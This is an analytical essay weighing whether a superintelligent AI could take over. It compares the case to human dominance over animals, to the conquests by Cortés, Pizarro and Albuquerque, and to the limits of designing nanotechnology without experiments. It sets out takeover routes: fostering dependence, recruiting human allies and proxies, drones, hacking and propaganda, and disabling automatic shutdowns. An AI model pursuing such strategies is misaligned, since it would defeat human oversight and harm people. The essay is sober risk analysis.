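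MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answers that an AI's advantages could be far larger than any gap between mammals. Transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire, and a scientist who thought a million times faster than a human would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had objected that speed only saves time, since a slower machine would eventually get to the same place. MIRI replies that time is what matters, and that a person who travelled back a thousand years with modern technology might come to dominate the world. Unlike the traveller, who would arrive with finished machines, a fast thinker would still have to build them.

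*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the analogy with human dominance relies on a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they don't control leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them. The post's author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area runs it. Humans seem to have crossed a threshold that no other animal has. There might be another threshold above us, but the author has seen no reason to be 90 percent confident of that.

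Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses human evolution to address what he calls the key question about self-improving AI, which is how much extra thinking ability an investment in better minds produces. Brains in the human lineage grew roughly fourfold over a few million years, and the gains in ability don't appear to have shrunk along the way. Evolution also had to fit each larger brain through the birth canal, and MIRI notes that widening it is harder than adding computers to an AI. These are reasons to expect machines to pass human ability, but they don't show whether the next fourfold increase would bring as much power as the last one, because the last one brought something no other species had.

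### What people learn from one another

Humans probably came to dominate other species through cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that build up over generations because people learn from one another. In *Better without AI*, David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. He attributes this change to culture, since innate intelligence had apparently not increased. He adds that nobody would explain the industrial revolution by a sudden improvement in brains.

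The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected much of the evidence for the importance of culture. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes his view that human brilliance comes from a shared "cultural brain", the information that communities pass down through generations. One way to test this is to look at clever people who lacked the right culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to look for a sea route through the Arctic. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island, and the 105 surviving men abandoned them in April 1848. They all died in a place where Inuit families had raised children for centuries. In Australia, Robert Burke and William Wills starved in 1861 while eating nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people knew how to prepare safely. Their companion John King survived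 because the Yandruwandha people took him in.

The Franklin case has a weakness, because a hundred men is far more than the island's hunting could easily support. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903 and did well after the Inuit taught him how to dress and travel, but he had a crew of only six. Even so, none of Franklin's officers worked out how to live there, although they had years to do so and their lives depended on it.

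Tests of young children support the same conclusion. In a 2007 study in *Science*, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same puzzles to 105 two-and-a-half-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks, such as finding a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks included copying a solution and following someone's gaze.

| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
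|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at handling the physical world, but they were about twice as good at learning from other people. Critics such as the primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that a human ran every test, so only the children were learning from their own species. Using human testers probably exaggerated the social gap, but it doesn't explain why the children had no lead on the physical tasks.

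National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* describes a test of whether animals can build on what others have learned. Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three increasingly difficult stages. In their 2012 paper, only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage, after 30 hours with the box, and no capuchin did. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children explained the puzzle, copied each other and shared their rewards, and those who received more help got further. Wild chimpanzees do pass on skills, but the skills hardly improve. Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, observes that their most advanced technology is still fishing for termites with twigs, as it was ten thousand years ago.

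### Tasmania and the size of a shared brain

If power comes from shared knowledge, it should shrink when fewer people share that knowledge. Henrich proposed in 2004 that this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia roughly 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there with some of the simplest tools on record. They had no bone tools, fish hooks or fitted winter clothes, although their ancestors had made bone tools for thousands of years.

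In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they know. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Copies also vary by an amount β, because some people are lucky or try something new. If *N* people are learning, the change in average skill from one generation to the next is

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is what people lose in copying, and the second is what they gain because the best of many copies may be better than the original. A skill survives only if *N* is at least about e^(α/β − 0.577). That takes about 1,700 people when α is eight times β, and about 4,500 when α is nine times β. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep a skill with the lower ratio and gradually lose one with the higher ratio, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

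Archaeologists and anthropologists dispute the case. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers make complicated tools where food is risky to obtain, and that Tasmania's simple ones suited its conditions. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological record doesn't support a link between population and complexity. Bone tools faded out only around 4,000 years ago, long after the island's isolation began, and Tasmanians may never have had some of the other missing tools. Henrich and several co-authors defended the theory the same year. One of their better examples comes from north-western Greenland, where an epidemic in the 1820s killed many older Inughuit. The survivors lost the ability to make kayaks and bows until migrants from Baffin Island taught them around 1862. This shows that a group can lose technology when it loses the people who can teach it, but not that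 population size explains the tools of whole continents.

All this supports Chapman on the importance of culture, but his dates look too late. DeLong's *What is man that thou art mindful* contains an estimate that cumulative culture is at least hundreds of thousands of years old, and probably millions. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* points out that Stone Age humans spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Hunters made wooden spears in Germany at least 200,000 years ago, and people crossed open sea to reach Australia by about 50,000 years ago.

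Even so, brains still matter. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee, Viki, in their home from 1947, and she learned to say only about four words. Bostrom credited brains with "complex social organization" and the accumulation of technology in a short 2009 essay, so he can accept most of what Henrich says. A small improvement in brains made a large amount of culture possible, and culture then gave humans their power. But another commenter on *Superintelligence 8* asks why we should assume that the crucial improvement was general intelligence, when it might have been a specific talent for storing and passing on information.

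### Nobody persuaded a mammoth

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 that humans live in a "cognitive niche", and Steven Pinker developed the idea in a 2010 paper. Antelopes evolve speed and plants evolve poisons over thousands of generations, but a hunter can invent a trap in an afternoon and improve it the next day, before the antelope can evolve a defence. Pinker thinks that knowledge of how things work, language and cooperation strengthened one another in humans. Knowledge is more valuable to people who can talk, because they can share it and still have it, and people who cooperate have more reason to talk. Pinker rejects AI takeover scenarios, but his account of our own rise is close to what Yudkowsky fears, because in both cases one side invents new attacks much faster than the other can adapt.

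Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich replied in 2011 that people live in a "cultural niche" and often don't understand why their own techniques work. Some Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc over several days to remove cyanide. Someone who skipped a step might notice nothing wrong for years, so copying the recipe would be safer than reasoning about it. If most human know-how came from long trial and error like this, cleverness alone would give an AI less of an advantage than Pinker's account suggests.

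Large animals were disappearing while all humans were still hunter-gatherers. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues (2004) compared how many genera (groups of related species) of animals over 44 kilograms each continent had lost by the end of the last ice age. The human arrival dates below are approximate, and researchers still dispute those for the Americas and Australia.

| Continent | Large-animal genera lost | First humans |
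|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18% | Evolved there |
| Eurasia | 36% | Earlier human species, about 2 million years ago |
| North America | 72% | At least 15,000 years ago |
| South America | 83% | At least 14,500 years ago |
| Australia | 88% | 50,000 to 65,000 years ago |

Christopher Sandom and colleagues mapped 177 lost species of large mammals in 2014 and found that human history explained the pattern of losses much better than climate did. Losses were lowest where animals had evolved alongside humans and highest where skilled hunters arrived suddenly.

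The main rival explanation for these extinctions is climate change, particularly in the Americas, where people spread as the ice age was ending. Mathew Stewart and colleagues (2021) found that declines in large North American animals followed changes in temperature, not growth in the human population. Donald Grayson and David Meltzer accept fewer than twenty sites as good evidence that people hunted the extinct North American animals, and these sites involve only five of the 37 lost genera. But most of the same animals had survived earlier warm periods. New Zealand is the clearest case of humans causing extinctions, because people arrived only about 700 years ago, when the climate was not changing greatly. Within roughly two centuries they had wiped out all nine species of moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms. So people certainly can exterminate large animals with simple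 weapons and fire. They were probably also a major cause of the extinctions on the continents, though how large a cause is disputed.

Hunters could have driven the moa to extinction without intending to. If hunting makes a slow-breeding population shrink by 2 percent a year, 99 percent of it is gone in about 230 years, and no single generation sees a collapse. Bales describes this kind of harm as coming from "power to" without "power over." The hunters killed moa for meat without directing the birds' behavior.

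Human power therefore came largely from social skills, but people used it against other animals mostly through technology. They needed language, teaching and trust to make good spears and hunt in groups, but they used these skills on each other, not on the mammoths they hunted. By analogy, an AI would have to share knowledge and work well with its own copies, but it might need no skill at persuading humans. Human dominance thus supports the engineering route much better than the social one. It isn't evidence against the social route, though, because mammoths couldn't have understood an offer.

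### Fences, foxes and honey

Domestic animals look like an exception, because people direct their behaviour every day. The world has about 830 million cattle, and domesticated mammals make up nearly 60 percent of total mammal mass, according to rough figures from the blog Do the Math. Humans gained this control partly through social instincts the animals already had. Sheep, cattle and horses live in groups with a leader or a ranking, and a person can take the top place. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counts 148 species of large wild plant-eating mammals, of which people had domesticated only 14. He lists the lack of such a ranking among the reasons domestication failed.

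But herders also relied on ropes, fences and knives, and on deciding which animals could breed. In 1959, Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia that separated breeding from training. His team bred only the tamest foxes on a fur farm and gave them no training. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that 18 percent of pups in the tenth generation whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs, and 35 percent did by the twentieth. Some of the farm foxes' ancestors were probably fairly tame already, which would have made the work quicker. Even so, the team made the foxes friendly by controlling the cages and choosing the parents, rather than by persuading them.

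A few wild animals respond to something closer to persuasion. In northern Mozambique, Yao honey hunters make a trill followed by a grunt to attract the greater honeyguide, a bird that leads them to bees' nests and eats the wax they leave behind. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016) found that this call gave a 54 percent chance of being shown a nest, compared with 16 percent for other sounds. The bird is free to leave and gains from the exchange, so this is a trade. Hunters also fool ducks with wooden decoys. In both cases, people exploit a signal the animal already trusts.

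Wolves may have begun their own domestication by feeding on scraps near human camps, before anyone had a use for dogs. Of these cases, this is the most worrying for people who fear an AI takeover by social means, because the wolves' descendants came to depend on humans through a series of small benefits. People could come to depend on an AI that offered cheap services in the same way. The AI couldn't breed people fast enough to matter, but it could reward and promote those who cooperated. To keep people who wanted to leave, it would need some means of confinement, and in the history of domestication those means were physical, such as fences.

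### What carries over to AI

Early humans had to build their culture from almost nothing, whereas an AI can start with most of what people have written down. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that anyone could have got much out of a modern language model in 1950, even with the right code and computers, because there was no internet to train it on. So the AI has inherited the product of our social learning, and it needs no superhuman social skill to use it.

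It can also copy that knowledge perfectly. In Henrich's model, this would make α zero, so no skill would be lost, however few copies there were. Population size would then matter less. Going from 4,000 learners to 250 million would make each generation's gain only about 2.2 times as large, because the gain rises with the logarithm of *N*. Identical copies would also tend to try the same things, which would make β smaller and slow the discovery of anything new. The model describes people learning crafts and is only a rough guide to machines, but it suggests that reliable memory might help an AI more than a vast population would.

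Magnus Vinding doubts that any of this would amount to another gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) argues that the step to symbolic language and cumulative technology could happen only once. A species can go from no physics to some physics a single time, and later improvements are matters of degree. The LessWrong post expresses a similar suspicion, that accumulating knowledge better than humans do may matter less than accumulating it at all. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, likewise credits communication for much of humanity's power. An AI slightly cleverer than one person would face billions of people who already pool what they know.

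Vinding uses chess ratings to show that the human range is wide. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A beginner is rated about 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would be rated about 3600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But the formula predicts that a player rated 700 points lower will get less than 2 percent of the possible score, so a perfect player would still beat Carlsen in nearly every game. An AI wouldn't need to be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees if it could beat us as reliably as a chess program beats Carlsen, though chess players start with equal pieces, unlike rivals in the real world.

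Humans are also a very different opponent from the animals they came to dominate. No chimpanzee ever studied a captured spear and made a better one, but people can copy an AI's inventions, use other AI systems against it, and understand in general terms what it might be doing. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas we can reason about minds more capable than our own. Understanding an attack doesn't guarantee that people can stop it, but it gives them a chance to prepare, which the moa didn't have.

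People can also make threats and agreements. Another commenter on the LessWrong post uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly can't steer will beat a cleverer one who wants to survive. If people built data centres that shut down automatically after certain kinds of attack, a rational AI might hold back even if it could outthink people. This works only if the AI believes the threat and can't disable the automatic shutdown, and an AI could make binding threats of its own.

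The biggest difference may be that our ancestors could find food, make tools and raise children without help from chimpanzees or the other animals they came to dominate, while an AI in a data centre depends on people for electricity and spare parts. In that respect it resembles Franklin's crew more than the Inuit. The crew's two ships carried more than a thousand books, but the men couldn't feed themselves once their supplies ran out.

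## What conquests of one human society by another show

Conquest resembles an AI takeover more closely than hunting does, because people, unlike mammoths, can copy weapons and make agreements. They also know their own country far better than the invaders do.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from three conquests of the early sixteenth century that a small force with a modest lead in technology and experience can sometimes take a very large region within a few years. The conquerors knew little about the places they attacked and spent much of their time fighting one another. Kokotajlo isn't a historian, but he later read three long books on the subject and stood by his claim.

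He argues against the idea that an AI starting out in one laboratory would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo instead calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror beats one rival at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. On this view, the most important factor is whether winning makes the conqueror stronger or weaker. An army that grows by 20 percent with every victory is about six times as large after ten victories, while one that shrinks by 5 percent with each one has lost about two-fifths of its strength.

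### Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in Tenochtitlan, its island capital. Cortés entered the city that November, and the Aztecs drove him out on the night of 30 June 1520. He began besieging it in May 1521, and it fell in August.

Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, quotes Cortés's own count of his men just before the siege: 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 foot soldiers. The AI Impacts post puts his local allies at 80,000 to 200,000 warriors, so there were 90 to 220 allies for every Spaniard.

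Cortés had more Spaniards when he lost Tenochtitlan than when he took it. He had about 1,300 in June 1520, because he had just won over most of an army that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. By the following spring he had roughly 900, but his allies had grown from a few thousand to many tens of thousands, his carpenters had built thirteen small warships for the lake, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders. The comparison shows that Spanish soldiers and weapons weren't enough by themselves, but it can't show which change mattered most, because they all happened over the same period.

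Townsend still considers technology decisive. In open country, steel armour stopped most arrows, and three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Cortés recorded the first death among his men several weeks into the campaign that followed his expulsion. The Aztecs adapted quickly. They made longer spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to spoil the gunners' aim, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. But they couldn't make gunpowder, and when they captured a cannon they could only sink it in the lake. They also couldn't stop ships from bringing more men and horses. Seven ships arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate the gap in equipment, and notes that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

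Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo stresses in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards before joining them. Cortés burned more than ten villages, and Tlaxcala, which already had a powerful enemy in the Aztecs, made peace. It then gave the Spaniards warriors, food, knowledge of the country and, after their defeat in 1520, a refuge.

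These alliances depended on who seemed to be winning. When the Aztecs captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards during the siege, many allies went home. In Cortés's account, the allies returned just after another ship had brought powder and crossbows. Townsend concludes that the Spaniards couldn't have won without allies, and couldn't have kept the allies without their technology. Tlaxcala's soldiers had kept the Aztecs out for decades but had never taken Tenochtitlan. Since the conquest required both weapons and alliances, the credit can't be divided between them.

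### How much smallpox did

In response to Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued that disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. If so, they are precedents for an engineered pandemic and are little evidence of what small leads in weapons or cunning can achieve. Kokotajlo replied that even if 90 percent of the population had died, a force outnumbered ten thousand to one would still have been outnumbered a thousand to one. Barnett answered that a society that loses so many people may no longer be able to act together at all.

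The epidemic that struck during the war killed a smaller share than that. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, compares the surviving Spanish and native accounts and rejects both another historian's claim that the outbreak was mild and the old estimate that half the population died. One of Cortés's soldiers put the toll at more than a quarter. A loss of that size hardly matters on Kokotajlo's arithmetic, since it only reduces odds of ten thousand to one to 7,500 to one.

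But McCaa's evidence about who died supports Barnett. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in September or October 1520. It killed Cuitlahuac, whose forces had expelled the Spaniards, after he had ruled for eighty days. A new Aztec ruler normally raided subject towns to show that they should still fear him. Cuitlahuac's young successor had no time for this, and Cortés won the towns over one by one. Cortés also wrote that so many chieftains were dying that people asked him to choose their replacements. He had a motive to say this, because he needed to justify appointing rulers without the king's permission.

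Smallpox killed Cortés's allies too. Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan leader who had argued for sheltering the defeated Spaniards, died of it, but only after his people had agreed to stay loyal. If he had died a few months earlier, Cortés might have had no refuge.

### Peru and the Indian Ocean

Kokotajlo's other two conquerors are Francisco Pizarro, who attacked the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Their conquests involved the same factors in different proportions.

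| | Mexico, 1519–21 | Peru, from 1532 | Indian Ocean, 1507–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invaders | 500, later about 900 | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Weapons | Steel, horses, guns, lake warships | Steel, horses, guns | Better ships and armour, but enemies sometimes had more cannon |
| Disease | Struck in the middle of the war | Struck before the invasion | No significant part |
| Local allies | Tens of thousands of warriors | Inca factions and subject peoples | Rivals of the ports' rulers |
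| Enemy's divisions | Subject towns resented Aztec tribute | A civil war had just been fought | Neighbouring states were rivals |

Smallpox had probably killed the Inca emperor several years before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's sons had gone to war over the succession. Pizarro got close to the winner, Atahualpa, by promising that he came in peace. He then ambushed Atahualpa's retinue, held him hostage for months and gave orders through him. After killing him, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco.

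Securing control of the country took much longer. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake Cuzco. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024) reviews R. Alan Covey's history of the war, which describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. So the defenders were closing the technical gap, but by then many Andean soldiers were fighting on the Spanish side. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

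Kokotajlo's best answer to Barnett is Albuquerque, who succeeded without an epidemic and against people who already had guns. But Albuquerque had local help. A privateer named Timoji encouraged him to attack Goa in 1510, and some Chinese merchants in the harbour helped him at Malacca in 1511. Kokotajlo also overstates Portuguese success when he describes their plan as complete by 1513. Defenders drove Albuquerque's men out of Calicut in 1510 and repelled them at Aden in 1513, and he didn't secure Hormuz until 1515.

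Barnett objected that Albuquerque took trading ports rather than civilisations. That limits the comparison, since a fort within reach of a fleet is much easier to hold than a country. But the fleet let Albuquerque survive his mistakes. He lost Goa within months of taking it, withdrew to his ships and retook it that November. An AI with copies that its opponents couldn't find would have a similar advantage.

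### Whose war it was

Many historians think the usual question, how so few Spaniards beat so many people, misdescribes what happened. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), points out that native and black fighters on the Spanish side vastly outnumbered the conquistadors. He argues that native people saw a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. Cortés presented the 1519 massacre of nobles at Cholula as his own precaution against treachery, but Restall attributes it to the Tlaxcalans, who wanted to punish the city for abandoning its alliance with them and joining the Aztecs.

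The familiar version comes largely from the winners. A Kirkus Reviews piece on Restall's later book about Cortés and the emperor Moctezuma traces most of the story of a trembling emperor to a single letter from Cortés to the king of Spain. Cortés had invaded without permission, and the king could lawfully annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he won in a just war. So it suited Cortés to write that Moctezuma had quickly sworn loyalty and then lived as his prisoner for months. Townsend thinks the arrest probably came only in April 1520, when the army from Cuba appeared and Cortés had little left to lose.

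Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) complains that Restall sometimes sets up straw men and that earlier revisionists had already dissected most of the myths. Still, his argument matters for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo gives much of the credit to the conquerors' "strategic and diplomatic cunning", whereas Restall, according to HistoryNet, considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was very lucky. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors could have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He suggests that they would have lacked experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts along the African coast.

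Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that the conquerors had no special cunning, and replies that this would strengthen his conclusion, because conquest would have taken even less skill. His reply works only if skill was the only requirement they might not have met. If a large native army was already willing to fight the Aztecs, then the conquest depended largely on luck and timing, and a mediocre AI couldn't count on either.

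Restall's account also doesn't explain why Spain ended up ruling Mexico if the Tlaxcalans and their neighbours won the war. Part of the reason is that Spanish ships kept coming, while no Mexican state could send an army to Spain. Carballo adds that the allies misjudged what they were agreeing to. States in the region usually taxed the peoples they defeated and left their politics and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect direct rule. They did negotiate some autonomy, which lasted through the sixteenth century. People who helped an AI defeat their rivals might make the same mistake by assuming it would treat them as earlier powerful partners had.

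### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He began with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar cases, and soon found Albuquerque. But someone who looks for successful conquests will find them no matter how many attempts failed. When a listener at his talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. He added that the Americas had no other empires like those of the Aztecs and Incas.

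One failure did involve an empire. Pedro de Alvarado, a former captain of Cortés, had invaded Guatemala alongside native soldiers who far outnumbered his Spaniards. In 1534 he took about 500 Spaniards, three times Pizarro's original force, to seize the northern Inca lands. This time he brought enslaved and conscripted people from Central America, and he plundered the communities he passed through. Many of his people froze to death crossing the Andes. He then found that rival Spaniards had arrived first, one of them with thousands of warriors from the local Cañari people. Alvarado sold his ships and went home. W. George Lovell, whose book on the expedition Dyck reviews, calls it a "doomed venture". Bad weather and Spanish competition were major reasons for the failure, so it isn't a clean test of how much allies matter. But Alvarado failed even though his weapons and experience were as good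 as his rivals'.

Other veterans did worse. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the army sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro in Peru, landed there in 1539 with some 600 men and more than 200 horses. He won battles for three years, died by the Mississippi and left no colony. Neither man found a large state whose ruler he could seize or whose tax collectors he could take over.

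If we count three successes against a dozen failures, the success rate is one in five. Spain could tolerate that rate because a failed expedition meant losing a few hundred men and didn't endanger Spain itself. A misaligned AI might get fewer chances, since one failure could put people on guard.

No conqueror has taken the whole world. One reader of the talk asked why not, if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that large empires suffer from slow communication and weakening loyalty. Another reader estimated that premodern empires rarely grew much beyond 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation. Copies of an AI might communicate and agree with one another more easily than Mongol princes did, but the conquistadors are not evidence of that, since they fought among themselves even while they were winning.

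Kokotajlo imagines a modern version in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge. The AI would act through human proxies and might need only better software for drones, hacking, intelligence and propaganda. Cortés's conquest of Mexico is a fair precedent for part of this, because a technical lead and ordinary diplomacy together achieved what neither had achieved alone. None of these conquests is a precedent for an AI that wins without local helpers, since Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque all had them. None of the three men needed superhuman social skill. Pizarro lied about coming in peace, and Cortés threatened to burn people's houses and offered them help against an enemy they already hated.

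## How far design can replace experiment

Cortés fought with guns and steel that Europeans had been improving for centuries. An AI that took the engineering route would need weapons nobody had built before, and in Yudkowsky's beaker story it gets them right with hardly any trials. Human inventors usually need years of trials because new devices fail in ways their designers didn't expect. Molecular nanotechnology is a good case for judging how many of those trials a very clever designer could skip, since people have been designing it for over forty years and trying to build it for almost twenty.

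### Why diamond

Chemists usually make a molecule by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would instead position reactive molecules and push them together so that they bond where the designer wants. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of Lego bricks and mechanosynthesis to placing every brick by hand.

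Eric Drexler, the engineer who first championed the idea, thinks pictures like this have done harm. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024), he explains that chemistry doesn't work by picking up single atoms and putting them down. The machines he has in mind would guide reactive molecules into place, much as enzymes do in living cells.

Heat makes every part of such a small machine jiggle, so a floppy arm would often miss its target. Researchers therefore favoured diamond and diamondoids, which are stiff cages of carbon atoms that resemble fragments of diamond. Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes a set of gears made of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in a haemoglobin molecule. Mindplex's *Launching MSEP* (2025) describes Drexler's new software for designing such parts, and notes that a gear like this exists only in simulations because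 current chemistry can't make it.

Forecasts based on the designs have been too optimistic. In 1986 Drexler expected molecular assemblers within thirty years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that they would arrive by 2010.

### A tool that worked on paper

In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to build with diamond. They would first show that mechanosynthesis worked, then assemble complicated structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

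For the first stage, they and two colleagues simulated a tool that would carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave it there. A tool this small can't grip and let go as a hand does, so it has to bond to the pair, then break that bond once the pair has bonded to the surface.

In the simulation, the pair bonded readily to the diamond, releasing about 3 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single chemical bonds). Pulling the tool away would take about 5, which a machine could supply. But the pull might break the pair's bond to the diamond instead of its bond to the tool, and breaking the bond to the diamond took less energy. A tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed to leave the pair on the diamond in four runs out of five, and one with silicon atoms failed every time. The tools would also stick together if their tips touched, and would pull hydrogen atoms off one another.

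A later paper disputed the failure rate, arguing that the first analysis was too simple. In its more advanced simulation, the germanium tool left the pair behind every time. So two simulations of one small movement gave success rates of 20 percent and 100 percent, and only an experiment could show which was more accurate.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticised the idea in a 2004 debate, but he agreed to try it. His team began in 2008, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images of the surface. The team's microscope scanned surfaces with a very sharp tip, which often became blunt. On silicon, the researchers could restore the tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond was too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it and bring it back. Diamond surfaces were also much harder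 to prepare than silicon ones, which researchers can smooth by heating them to about 1,200°C. The team switched to silicon, where it flipped atoms between two positions by mechanical force alone.

The Nottingham team never found out which bond would break, because they couldn't see the surface well enough to tell whether a tool had left anything on it. The simulations couldn't have predicted this problem, because they started from a perfect tip above a clean surface and didn't model how hard it was to get either.

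Someone might still have been able to predict it. In 2004 Moriarty, drawing on years of laboratory work, had warned that molecules often stuck to the tip and ruined an experiment, and that even locating one tool with another would be extremely difficult. An AI could read everything experimenters have written about such problems, which no theorist could, but there may be little written about a new material.

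Nielsen describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American bomb test that the designers expected to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because an ingredient they had expected to stay inert took part in the reaction. Eight years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that a thermonuclear explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. Excellent scientists were confident in both calculations, and it took a test to show that the one for Castle Bravo was wrong.

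### What a computer can calculate

The size of the calculations limits how far an AI could replace laboratory work with simulation, even though physicists know the laws that govern atoms very well. To describe *N* electrons exactly, with *K* possible positions along each of the three dimensions of space, a computer has to store about *K*^(3*N*) numbers. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. With only ten positions per dimension, describing them takes about 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

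Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks the density of electrons across space instead of following each one. Its results are often accurate enough to be useful, but chemists have to check them against experiments or slower, more accurate calculations. Nobody has shown that today's approximations are close to the best possible, and an AI might find much better ones.

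An AI could also choose designs that are easy to predict. Drexler thinks existing software can easily model the machinery he proposes, since stiff parts moving slowly don't usually break or form bonds. Once designers understand a few components thoroughly, they can combine them without modeling the electrons again, as chip designers do with transistors. This argument is more convincing for the gears of a nanofactory than for the tools that would build them, because those tools have to break and form bonds.

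Critics of the beaker story argue that the first components are the hard part. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every chip on it and published the results. No comparable catalogue of parts exists for molecular machines. To compile one, an AI would have to make the parts, see how they failed and try again, so it couldn't build nanobots in a single attempt. It also couldn't easily collect the data by slipping extra measurements into unrelated research, since experiments that don't involve molecular machines would teach it very little about them.

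### Cells, bones and protein folding

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that living cells prove self-copying molecular machines can exist and offer a way to start building new ones. Ribosomes make only proteins, but proteins can build with other materials. In bone, for example, they guide calcium and phosphorus into place. An AI might design proteins that assemble something stiffer than protein, then use the result to make better tools.

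Evolution probably missed many such designs. Freely turning wheels, for example, appear to have evolved only three times, all at the molecular scale, although any engineer can design one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a thousand designs might fail, but only one has to succeed. They expect building such machines to be "mostly like a cognitive challenge" for a superintelligence, with a fairly short testing phase.

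Evolution needed billions of years and an enormous number of failures to produce the cells we have, so an engineer can do far better than evolution and still need a decade.

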